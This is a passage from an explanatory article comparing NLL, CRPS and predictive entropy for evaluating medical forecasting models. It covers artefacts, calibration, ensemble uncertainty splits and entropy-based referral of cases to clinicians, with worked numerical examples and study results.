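NLL's main advantage is its strong response to confident errors. Suppose the model had given the patient in septic shock a standard deviation of 2 mm Hg instead of 8, and the pressure fell to 57. The CRPS would rise from 10.7 to 13.9 mm Hg, but the NLL would rise from 4.8 to 29.7. For the same reason, ignoring rare heart-rate crises added 0.44 nats to the NLL but barely changed the expected CRPS.

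NLL can also score a whole trajectory by using the joint density of all its values, so the score depends on how the hours are related. In the earlier example, one model put the chance of three low hours in a row at 0.7% and the other at 19%. If all three hours are low, the log scores for that event are 5.0 and 1.7. Averaging the NLL hour by hour would lose this difference, as averaging the CRPS does.

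If a forecast gives an event a probability of zero and the event happens, the NLL is infinite, and so is the mean over any set of forecasts that includes it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from several agencies. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of forecasts from Trinity College Dublin. But the Korean forecasts' mean log score (NLL) was infinite, compared with 0.587 for Trinity's.

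Dimitriadis and colleagues explain the disagreement by writing each score as a weighted sum of the losses of decision makers who act at different probability thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that, under the log score, it is "an unforgivable sin" to state a probability of zero for something very improbable. Whether the objection applies in medicine depends on the decision. The difference between a 0.01% and a 1% risk may not matter for a routine blood test but could matter a great deal for a fatal drug reaction.

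Evaluators often avoid infinite scores by replacing forecasts of zero with a tiny minimum probability, and the size of that minimum can affect the result. If an event occurs after a forecast of zero, it adds 13.8 nats to the total when the minimum is one in a million and 34.5 when it is one in 10¹⁵. Papers should therefore state the minimum and how many forecasts it replaced.

### Spikes and rounded values

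NLL needs a density for continuous outcomes, but many models don't produce one. If a model produces 50 simulated pressures, an evaluator must smooth them into a density, and the amount of smoothing changes the score. The earlier forecast of tumour size needs a mixed rule that combines a probability that the tumour disappears with a density for the remaining sizes, and every model in the comparison must use the same rule.

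A density also has no upper limit, which creates a loophole when the same value recurs. Charted vital signs are a common case, because staff record whole numbers and often favour multiples of 5 or 10. Suppose 5% of charted heart rates are exactly 80. A model could move 5% of its probability into a narrow spike at 80:

- At every other value, its density falls by 5%, which costs about 0.05 nats.
- Each time the spike becomes ten times narrower, the density at 80 grows about tenfold, which lowers the mean NLL by 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.12 nats.

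The spike can narrow without limit, so the model could forecast the other 95% of readings poorly and still have a lower mean NLL than a model with no spike.

Evaluators can close the loophole by scoring the probability of the whole interval that rounds to the recorded value, here 79.5 to 80.5. This turns the outcomes into categories, so the NLL can't fall below zero. The change makes almost no difference for forecasts much wider than the rounding. In the forecast for the patient in septic shock, the interval from 56.5 to 57.5 has a probability of 0.0086, so the NLL is still 4.76. If staff round to the nearest 5 or 10, the interval has to be wider.

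### Units and artefacts

A density is a probability per unit, so the NLL changes with the unit. Suppose a model forecasts a blood glucose of 8 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the forecast is the true distribution, its expected NLL is 1.82 nats. In mg/dL, the unit that American hospitals use, values are 18 times as large, so the same forecast has a mean of 144 and a standard deviation of 27. Every density is divided by 18, so the expected NLL rises by log 18 = 2.89 nats, to 4.71.

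Standardising the data has a similar effect. Dividing pressures by an overall standard deviation of 10 mm Hg lowers the NLL by 2.30 nats. NLLs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same outcomes on the same scale. Changing the scale doesn't affect the difference between two models on the same data, because it shifts both scores equally.

Artefacts are a more serious problem. Suppose a loose electrode produces a heart rate of 300 beats per minute when the forecast is normal with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. The reading lies 44 standard deviations from the mean, and its NLL is 970 nats. If the model is otherwise perfect, this one reading raises the mean NLL over 1,000 readings from 3.03 to 4.00 nats. Its CRPS is 217 beats per minute, which adds only about 0.22 to a mean of 2.8.

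That single reading can reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with the same means but a standard deviation of 10 for every reading would have an average negative log-likelihood of 3.59 nats on the same data, 0.41 better than the first model. Yet its 90% intervals would contain about 99.9% of outcomes, compared with about 90% for the first model.

The penalty is so large because the tails of a normal distribution fall off very fast. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, and with the same centre and scale it would give the artefact a penalty of 18 nats instead of 970. Removing impossible readings before scoring also solves the problem, provided the evaluator sets the rule in advance and applies it to every model. Removing readings merely because the model assigned them low probability would hide the failures that NLL is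 good at exposing.

### A small calibration error with an unlimited penalty

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which NLL greatly exaggerates a calibration error. Two equally large groups have true risks of 10% and 90%. A model separates the groups but predicts risks that are too extreme, ε and 1 − ε, where ε is smaller than 10%.

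They measured miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average that can result from multiplying each outcome's deviation from its forecast by a weight that depends on the forecast. The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and change gradually as the forecast changes. As ε shrinks, the deviations approach +0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other, and the error approaches 0.05.

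Recalibration would change the stated risks to 10% and 90% and lower the expected log loss (the usual name for NLL when outcomes are yes or no) to 0.33. The table shows how much loss recalibration would remove.

| Stated risks | Smooth calibration error | Log loss that recalibration would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | 0.044 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.049 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million, and its complement | 0.050 | 1.06 |
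| 1 in a trillion, and its complement | 0.050 | 2.44 |

Each further thousandfold reduction in ε adds 0.69 nats to the negative log-likelihood, without limit, even though the gap between stated and actual risk stays at about ten percentage points. In contrast, recalibration would lower the Brier score by at most 0.01, however small ε becomes.

NLL can still be used to detect miscalibration. Błasiok and colleagues show that a forecast of a yes-or-no event is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its stated probabilities would lower its expected score under a strictly proper rule, such as NLL. However, the size of the improvement in NLL from an unrestricted adjustment is a poor guide to how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. They recovered a quantitative link between NLL and calibration by limiting how far and how abruptly the adjustment may move the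 log-odds of each forecast.

### Training on NLL

Developers use NLL to fit models as well as to evaluate them. Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard method of classical statistics. The true distribution has the lowest expected NLL, but a model trained this way can still be miscalibrated if it can't represent that distribution or if it fits the training patients better than new ones.

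Błasiok and colleagues illustrate the first failure with logistic regression. In their example, half the cases are negative, with a predictor spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with the predictor spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true risk is 0% when the predictor is below −1, 50% when it is between −1 and 1, and 100% when it is above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives a risk of about 80% for predictor values just below 1, where the true risk is 50%. A forecast of 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

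The second failure affects neural networks that predict both a mean and a variance for each case. A large network can fit every training outcome almost exactly. The errors in the third term of the normal NLL then vanish, and the score can fall further only if the network reduces log σ. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained such networks on molecular, image and tabular data and found that the predicted variances often shrank almost to zero. The NLL on new cases was extremely poor until they rescaled the variances using data that the networks had not seen. The original variances often ranked cases correctly by uncertainty but were on the wrong scale.

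Even without such a collapse, the variance tends to be too small. A mean fitted to a case's own outcome moves towards that outcome, so the remaining error understates the error on a new case. Regier (2026) shows in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* that the two expected squared errors differ by twice the covariance between the outcome and its fitted mean. In one experiment with 10,000 simulated training cases, calibration worsened steadily throughout training, even though the predicted means improved for 337 passes through the data. The usual safeguard, stopping at the best NLL on separate validation data, selected pass 278, when the means were still improving but the variances were already too small.

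Across three simulated problems, the average squared standardised error on new cases reached 1.51 with standard training, whereas the correct value is 1. At 1.51, 90% intervals would contain about 82% of outcomes if the errors were normal and the predicted spread were too small by the same factor in every case. Regier then divided the training cases into ten parts, predicted the means in each part with a network trained on the other nine, and fitted the spread to the resulting errors. This brought the average to within a few per cent of 1 in every setting except one, where it was 1.15. The problem disappears when new simulations are easy to produce, but hospitals can't collect data from new patients on demand.

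Other researchers have reported variances that are too large. During training, each case moves the predicted mean in proportion to its error divided by its predicted variance, so a case with a large variance has little influence on the mean. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics paper, notes that a network may therefore compensate for poor means with high variance instead of improving them. Seitzer and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that training often got stuck this way, because regions with a poor early fit received less and less weight. They proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each case's gradient contribution by a power of its predicted variance to restore some of that weight. A network stuck this way could still be calibrated, because its large variances may correctly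 describe its large errors, but its forecasts would be wider than necessary.

Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see this problem when they trained networks until the means stopped improving. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon because they used validation NLL to decide when to stop. Regier's experiment is consistent with that explanation, since validation NLL reached its best value before the means did. It also suggests that training for longer isn't enough, because the variances then need correction on separate data.

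Such corrections can improve NLL without improving calibration to the same degree. Jordahn and colleagues compared two ways of adding variances to AllScAIP, a large model that predicts the energies of molecules. Averaging several variance predictors gave an NLL of −1.94 and a calibration error of 0.053. A single combined predictor had a worse NLL, −1.59, but a lower calibration error, 0.025.

Networks trained on NLL are often miscalibrated on ordinary datasets too. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained networks on 57 tabular datasets with between 135 and 50,000 cases. The networks predicted mixtures of normal distributions, which can take many more shapes than a single bell curve. For a range of quantiles, they compared the predicted share of outcomes below each quantile with the actual share in new cases. The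 gaps varied widely between datasets but were large on many of them. Adjusting the forecasts after training, using a separate set of cases, gave the best calibration.

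## What does predictive entropy measure, and what can it not show?

Predictive entropy, the measure of a forecast's spread, equals the average NLL that the forecast would receive if outcomes followed it exactly. For a forecast that gives K categories the probabilities p₁, …, p_K,

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

and a category with zero probability adds nothing. The earlier performance-status forecast (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 for grades 0 to 4) has an entropy of 1.33 nats.

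Entropy over K categories ranges from 0, when one category has all the probability, to log K, when all are equally likely. With five grades the maximum is 1.61 nats, so this forecast is much closer to complete uncertainty than to certainty.

Many papers report entropy in bits, using base-2 logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Others rescale it. For example, *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a method for medical decision support, defines a confidence score as 1 − H/log K and sends a case to human review if the score falls below a threshold. This score runs from 0 to 1 but is not the probability of being right. A forecast that gives 90% to one of two outcomes scores only 0.53.

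For a continuous outcome with forecast density f, the sum becomes an integral:

H(f) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

The entropy of a normal forecast is 1.42 + log σ. The forecast for the patient in septic shock has a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg, so its entropy is 3.50 nats. Like the NLL, the entropy of a density can be negative and has no lower limit. The earlier lactate forecast has an entropy of −0.88 nats. Changing the unit shifts the entropy and the NLL by the same amount.

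Entropy cannot be negative when the outcome is divided into bins. *Brain-PACE* (Maddox, Newman and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the time between two brain scans of the same person, using 80 bins of 0.1 years. It reported entropy as a percentage of the maximum, log 80 = 4.38, alongside the CRPS and the coverage of prediction intervals. But this percentage depends on the choice of bins. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 years, it is about 69% with these bins and 53% with 16 bins of 0.5 years.

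### Why low entropy is not a good score

Neither formula contains the observed outcome. If the forecast for the patient in septic shock had a mean of 102 mm Hg instead of 72, its entropy would still be 3.50 nats, even if the pressure turned out to be 72. Or suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of some event and half have a 90% risk. A model that swaps the two groups' risks has the same entropy for every patient, 0.33 nats, as a model that gets every risk right. Entropy alone therefore can't measure accuracy or calibration, and it gives some evidence about calibration only when an evaluator compares it with the forecasts' NLL.

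Entropy would also be an improper score. The proof takes two lines:

- If the penalty for stating F is H(F), the expected penalty is H(F) whatever distribution G the outcomes follow.
- For categories, H(F) is lowest when F puts all its probability on one value, so the best strategy is to name any value with certainty, right or wrong.

The incentive to narrow forecasts is even stronger with densities, because the penalty falls without limit as they narrow. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (2025) nevertheless treats one model's lower entropy as evidence that the model is better.

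### Order and distance

The full performance-status scale runs from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead). A forecast split evenly between grades 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and so does one split evenly between grades 0 and 5. An oncologist could plan treatment around the first forecast but hardly around the second. Their entropies are equal because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which grades they belong to.

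The same happens with continuous outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's pressure is equally likely to be near 50 or near 90 mm Hg, with a standard deviation of 2 around each value. The entropy is 2.81 nats, lower than the 3.50 nats of the normal distribution centered on 72 with a standard deviation of 8. But the forecast's overall standard deviation is 20 mm Hg, and the patient has an even chance of severe hypotension.

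One way to account for order is to ask a yes-or-no question at each boundary (is the grade at or below 0, at or below 1, and so on) and add up the entropies of the answers. The forecast split between grades 0 and 1 is uncertain at one boundary, so its total is still 0.69, while the forecast split between 0 and 5 is uncertain at all five, so its total is 3.47. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) tested similar measures, which also reduce an ordered outcome to yes-or-no questions. On 23 tabular datasets, these measures identified misclassified cases and large errors better than standard entropy did.

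Training with a loss that accounts for order, such as the absolute error between grades, does not solve the problem, because such a loss can reward false certainty, as in the earlier example of the doctor. Haas and Hüllermeier therefore recommend training with log loss and accounting for order only when measuring uncertainty.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, often copies of one network with different random starting values. Its forecast is the average of its members' forecasts. The entropy of that average splits into two parts:

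H(average forecast) = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

The disagreement term, called mutual information, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the ensemble's forecast from its members' forecasts, so it is zero when all members agree. The table gives the split, in nats, for four patients, using an ensemble of four models that predict the risk of hypotension.

| Risks from the four models | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
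|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 30%, 30%, 70%, 70% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first three patients have the same average risk, 50%, and so the same total entropy. Researchers commonly interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome itself, and the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Under this interpretation, the first patient's outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, while the third patient is unlike those in the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split as standard for choosing which cases to label next, deciding which predictions to withhold and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

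The arithmetic is correct, but the interpretation is doubtful. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the average member entropy is only the members' estimate of the noise. When epistemic uncertainty is high, that estimate may be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which. Mutual information also fails to reach its maximum when epistemic uncertainty is complete. If the members' predicted risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, mutual information is 0.19 nats. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when half the members predict a risk of 0% and half predict 100%, which is a much more specific claim about the risk.

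Another objection is that the measured disagreement for the same gap between members' predictions depends on the level of risk. It is 0.026 nats when two models predict 1% and 11%, but only 0.005 when they predict 45% and 55%. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) avoids this by splitting variance instead of entropy, so the disagreement is the variance of the members' predicted risks. Variance is still open to a different objection, because it is also lower when all risks are equally plausible (0.08) than when the members are split evenly between 0% and 100% (0.25).

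In practice, the two parts of the entropy often fail to separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) computed both parts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their rank correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods that produced such a split, so images with a high value of one tended to have a high value of the other. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs can also be hard to learn from.

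Other critics dispute that mutual information measures the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that it only estimates this quantity, sometimes with a large error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the measure is inconsistent with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part.

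The word "noise" can also mislead clinicians. A patient's blood pressure may be unpredictable from the charted vital signs but predictable to a nurse who can see that an infusion is about to run out. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that people using a decision-support system often have information that the model lacks, so they may still make a better estimate when the model reports only aleatoric uncertainty. High average member entropy is therefore not a reason to withhold a case from a clinician.

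### Ranking cases for referral

Entropy is useful for deciding which cases a clinician should review. A hospital could let a model handle the cases with the lowest entropy and refer the rest to clinicians. This can work even if the stated probabilities are wrong, as long as the model's errors are concentrated among the high-entropy cases.

Evaluators test the ranking with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the cases by entropy, keep the lowest-entropy share (the coverage), and compute the error rate among those cases (the risk). They repeat this for every level of coverage. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 patients, and 8 of those 10 are among the 20 patients with the highest entropy. At 80% coverage, the risk is 2 in 80, or 2.5%. If entropy had no relation to error, the risk would stay near 10% at every level of coverage.

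Many papers summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, but the definition varies. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts its curve at a coverage of one case rather than zero and divides the area by the width of the remaining coverage range, which gives slightly larger values. According to the same paper, pooling test cases from several models can give a different area from averaging the models' separate areas.

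The area under the curve depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on the ranking. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) ranked predictions by entropy for three methods of getting probabilities from a language model. The error rates at 80% coverage were 13%, 40% and 59%, but they were already 21%, 49% and 63% on all cases. The shape of the curves was more informative. For the best method, the error rate rose smoothly from 0% to 21% as coverage increased. For the next best, it swung between 14% and 49% over the first half of the range, so referral removed roughly as many correct predictions as wrong ones.

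For a measured quantity such as heart rate, evaluators can measure how uncertainty correlates with the size of the error. Wang and colleagues built their prediction intervals on the hypothesis that this correlation is positive. They argued that an uncertainty value of 5 means little to a clinician, while a range of 160 to 164 beats per minute is easy to interpret.

However, the correlation between entropy and absolute error doesn't test calibration. Suppose pressures have a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg around the forecast mean for half of a unit's patients and 16 mm Hg for the other half. Even a perfect forecaster's entropy has a correlation of only 0.56 with absolute error, because a very uncertain forecast is sometimes close by chance. A model that doubles every standard deviation is miscalibrated, but the correlation is still 0.56 because doubling adds the same 0.69 nats to every entropy.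 If all the patients had the same standard deviation, a perfect forecaster would have the same entropy for everyone, and entropy wouldn't correlate with error.

Risk-coverage curves have the same limitation. With two possible outcomes, ranking patients by entropy is the same as ranking them by how close their stated risk is to 50%. Multiplying every patient's log-odds by three would make the forecasts far more extreme without changing the patients' order or the curve.

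How well entropy can rank errors depends on how much information it carries about them. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a general limit. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. If a share p of predictions is correct, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, then

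|AUC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

If a model is 90% accurate and its predictive entropy carries 0.001 nats of information about whether a prediction is correct, the AUC for using entropy to separate correct from incorrect predictions must lie between 0.43 and 0.57. In some constructed cases, entropy carries almost no information about correctness.

Even when entropy ranks errors well, it may not show which treatment decisions are hardest. If doctors treat patients with a risk of at least 10%, the hardest decisions are near 10%, where the entropy is 0.33 nats. A patient with a 50% risk has the maximum entropy, 0.69 nats, but clearly qualifies for treatment. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong.

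### Results from clinical studies

Referral by entropy often works well on patients similar to those in the training data. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, classified brain scans into three types of tumour or no tumour. The model analysed each scan 20 times, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and averaged the predictions. Sharma then ranked the 1,112 test images by the entropy of that average. Withholding the 5% with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%, so about 56 referrals removed roughly half of the 40 or so errors.

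The ranking was useful even though these forecasts were not well calibrated. The model was underconfident, which produced an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of about 0.07.

Errors were even more concentrated in high-entropy cases in *Early-fusion hybrid CNN-transformer models for multiclass ovarian tumor ultrasound classification* (2025). The error rate was negligible in the half of cases with the lowest entropy, about 8% in the ninth decile and 43% in the tenth. A model for breast cancer subtypes in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* (2026) needed far more referrals. Its accuracy was 79% on all cases, 89% on the 70% with the lowest entropy and 94% on the half with the lowest entropy.

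Total entropy seems to be a better guide to errors than disagreement between models. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five-member ensembles to tell benign from malignant nodules in 5,000 ultrasound images and tested them on held-out images. Before seeing the test results, they chose mutual information, which measures disagreement between the models, as their main measure. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.045 for mutual information and 0.031 for the probability of the more likely class. With two classes, that probability ranks cases in the same order as total entropy.

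Their triage rule sent an image to a radiologist if its uncertainty was high or its predicted risk was intermediate. Otherwise it recommended for or against a needle biopsy. With mutual information, the rule referred 31% of images and wrongly advised against biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant ones (0.39%). With the class probability, it referred 32% of images and wrongly advised against biopsy for 0.14% of malignant ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* (2026) likewise found a steadier trade-off between accuracy and coverage with combined uncertainty than with the epistemic part alone.

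Entropy does not reflect which mistakes are dangerous. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten referral rules on data in which some classes were critical. Using entropy to refer 20% of all cases meant referring 42% of the critical ones. A rule based on uncertainty about the critical classes referred 27% of them and, across all levels of coverage, had the lowest rate of missed critical cases among those it did not refer. Its overall error rate was slightly higher. Referring more critical cases is acceptable if specialists have time to see them, but a hospital with few specialists might prefer the rule that refers fewer.

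### Confident errors and unfamiliar patients

Referral based on entropy can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* (2025) compared four strategies for liver cancer screening. Two of them made 487 and 524 errors, with a median entropy of only 0.094 bits for both. For a yes-or-no question, that means about 99% certainty. A rule that referred every case with less than 90% certainty would have missed at least half of these errors. The other two strategies made 421 and 470 errors on average, with median entropies of 0.610 and 0.469 bits, so referral could have caught more of their errors.

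An ensemble may not help, because its members learn from the same data and can share the same mistake. If all four models in the earlier table give a 5% risk to a patient who is about to become hypotensive, their disagreement is zero.

Entropy usually rises for unfamiliar patients, but not always by enough. In a separate test, the breast cancer study trained its model on four subtypes and then gave it patients with a fifth. Mean entropy doubled, from 0.133 to 0.271. Every prediction for these patients was wrong because the model could only choose among the original four subtypes, yet mean entropy was less than 20% of the maximum for four classes.

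In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how referral changes when images come from a different source. They trained five-member ensembles to detect abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. In one experiment they split the images randomly into training and test sets, and in the other they trained on 837 images of one resolution and tested on 5,909 images of other resolutions.

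| | Random split | Different resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test images | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy on the quarter with the lowest entropy | 100% | 85.2% |
| Mean entropy of correct predictions | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| Mean entropy of wrong predictions | 0.509 | 0.406 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.015 | 0.172 |

Correct predictions became less confident on the unfamiliar images, while wrong ones became more confident. Entropy still ranked errors better than chance, but the gap between the mean entropies of correct and wrong predictions shrank by almost three-quarters. The smaller training set probably explains part of the decline, and differences in anatomy or equipment between the resolution groups may also contribute.

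Most of the errors behind the 85% accuracy were missed abnormalities, which are dangerous in cases that skip specialist review. In the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, the ensemble correctly cleared 98.5% of normal images but detected only 61% of abnormal ones. These rates imply about 220 errors among the 1,477 images, of which roughly 200 were missed abnormalities. If a hospital had automated those cases, no specialist would have looked at them. Recalibrating on some of the new images reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036, but the recalibration method does not change the order of cases by entropy, so it could not have improved the choice of which images to refer.

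The laryngeal part of the study gave better results, with no errors in the most confident quarter of predictions. But that quarter contained only about 18 of the 73 test patients, so a true error rate of 10% would have produced no errors about 15% of the time.

Sometimes the main problem is too many referrals. Sadib and colleagues applied their thyroid ensemble and thresholds, unchanged, to 614 images from another dataset. They had set the uncertainty threshold so that half of the original images would pass, but only 21% of the new ones did. The rule also referred images with intermediate risks, so radiologists would have had to review 84% of the new images in total. The expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

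Those referrals prevented some mistakes, but the remaining recommendations were less reliable than intended. The thresholds were meant to ensure that at least 95% of nodules recommended for biopsy were malignant, but in the new dataset 72 of 94 (77%) were. The rule advised against biopsy for only six images, all benign, which is far too few to show that such advice is safe.

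## Do the three measures agree on which forecast is best?

The three measures can rank the same forecasts in three different orders. Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three forecasters each predict a normal distribution with the correct mean, but their standard deviations are 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected NLL | Entropy | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
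|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 | 0.726 | 59% |
| 1 (true) | 0.564 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.737 | 2.112 | 99.9% |

The CRPS column comes from the distance formula. If the stated standard deviation is s, the difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with variance 1 + s², and the difference between two draws is normal with variance 2s². A normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has an average absolute value of √(2v/π), so

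expected CRPS = [√(2(1 + s²)) − s] / √π

The other two columns share their first two terms:

expected NLL = ½ log(2π) + log s + 1/(2s²)

entropy = ½ log(2π) + log s + ½

The NLL and the entropy differ only in the last term. The NLL divides the actual mean squared error, which is 1, by the stated variance. The entropy uses the stated variance in place of the actual error, so the ratio is always 1.

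CRPS and NLL are both lowest for the true forecast, as strictly proper scores must be. But they rank the two wrong forecasts in opposite order, with the narrow one better by CRPS and the wide one better by NLL. Entropy is lowest for the narrow forecast, whose 90% intervals miss 41% of outcomes.

### Why the two proper scores disagree

Doubling the standard deviation adds 0.092 to the expected CRPS, exactly twice what halving it adds. The added penalty is the squared gap between the forecast CDF and the true CDF, so it stays the same if the two swap places. Stating a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore adds the same penalty as stating 1 when the truth is 2. The second error is a halving on a scale twice as large, and CRPS grows in proportion to scale, so stating 0.5 when the truth is 1 adds half as much.

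CRPS can penalize false certainty only lightly. A forecaster who puts all the probability on 0 has an infinite NLL, but their expected CRPS is 0.798, the same as that of a forecaster who states a standard deviation of 2.83.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that such asymmetries occur in a broad class of proper scores, including CRPS, NLL and the energy score. They also show that forecasters can gain by hedging when the distribution of outcomes shifts. For example, suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg at the hospital that built a model, but at the next hospital the standard deviation is equally likely to be 4 or 16 mm Hg. Among normal forecasts with the right mean, a stated standard deviation of 11.7 mm Hg gives the lowest expected NLL at the next hospital, while 9.2 mm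 Hg gives the lowest expected CRPS.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many cases, because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best.

The problem also arises with real models. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared models on 101 regression datasets under a range of proper scores and found that the rankings changed with the score. It also cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers, in which the rank correlation between Brier-score and log-score rankings was only 0.15.

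### Which proper score should decide?

One argument for NLL is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the density a model gave to the observed outcome. If two models gave the same density to every pressure that a hospital observed, the observations give no reason to prefer either model. Their NLLs are equal, but their CRPS values may differ because the models spread probability differently over pressures that no patient had.

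The difference between two models' total NLLs also measures evidence, because it is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, the factor by which the data should change the odds between them. In the table, the true forecast has a lower NLL than the widest one by 0.318 nats per patient. Over 100 patients that is 31.8 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 65 trillion to one. A total CRPS difference of 9.2 has no such interpretation.

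The likelihood ratio is also the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions if one of them is true, but in this example it gives NLL only a small advantage over CRPS. An evaluator needs about 28 patients with NLL, or 32 with CRPS, for the expected difference between the true and narrow forecasts to reach two standard errors. For the true and wide forecasts, about 11 patients are enough with either score. The much larger differences in the NLL column mostly reflect a different scale, since NLL also varies more from patient to patient.

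Supporters of CRPS can reply that no clinical model is exactly true, so an evaluator is nearly always comparing wrong forecasts, and it matters how close each one comes. CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that the square root of its expected excess over the best possible score is a true distance between distributions. This is not true of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the corresponding excess for NLL.

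CRPS is also more robust to outliers than negative log-likelihood. Adding one faulty reading, ten standard deviations from the mean, to the 100 patients above shifts the difference in total negative log-likelihood by 36.8 nats in favour of the wide forecast, enough to reverse the result. A single reading can shift the difference in total CRPS by at most 0.56 in that direction, so the true forecast keeps nearly all of its lead of 9.2.

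CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and can be computed without a density. Landsgesell and colleagues had to convert forecasts given as samples or quantiles into histograms before computing density-based scores. They describe this conversion as a form of smoothing, so the scores depend partly on how the forecasts were smoothed.

The scaled CRPS combines some of these advantages by correcting for the extra weight that CRPS gives to patients with more variable outcomes. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) recommends it for comparing forecasts of different spread. Its expected values for the three forecasts in the table are 1.295, 1.060 and 1.198, so, like NLL, it ranks the narrow forecast below the wide one. Much of the disagreement between CRPS and NLL over width therefore comes from scale, not from whether a score rewards near misses.

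Neither case is strong enough to make one score best for every purpose, and Landsgesell and colleagues reach the same conclusion about scoring rules in general. NLL seems the better choice when small probabilities affect treatment, the models produce densities and the data are clean. CRPS is safer for raw monitor readings and for models that produce only samples. Researchers should choose the score before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their model, but they should still report both. If the rankings differ, they can look for the reason among the patients who contribute most to the NLL difference.

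### Every proper score has an entropy

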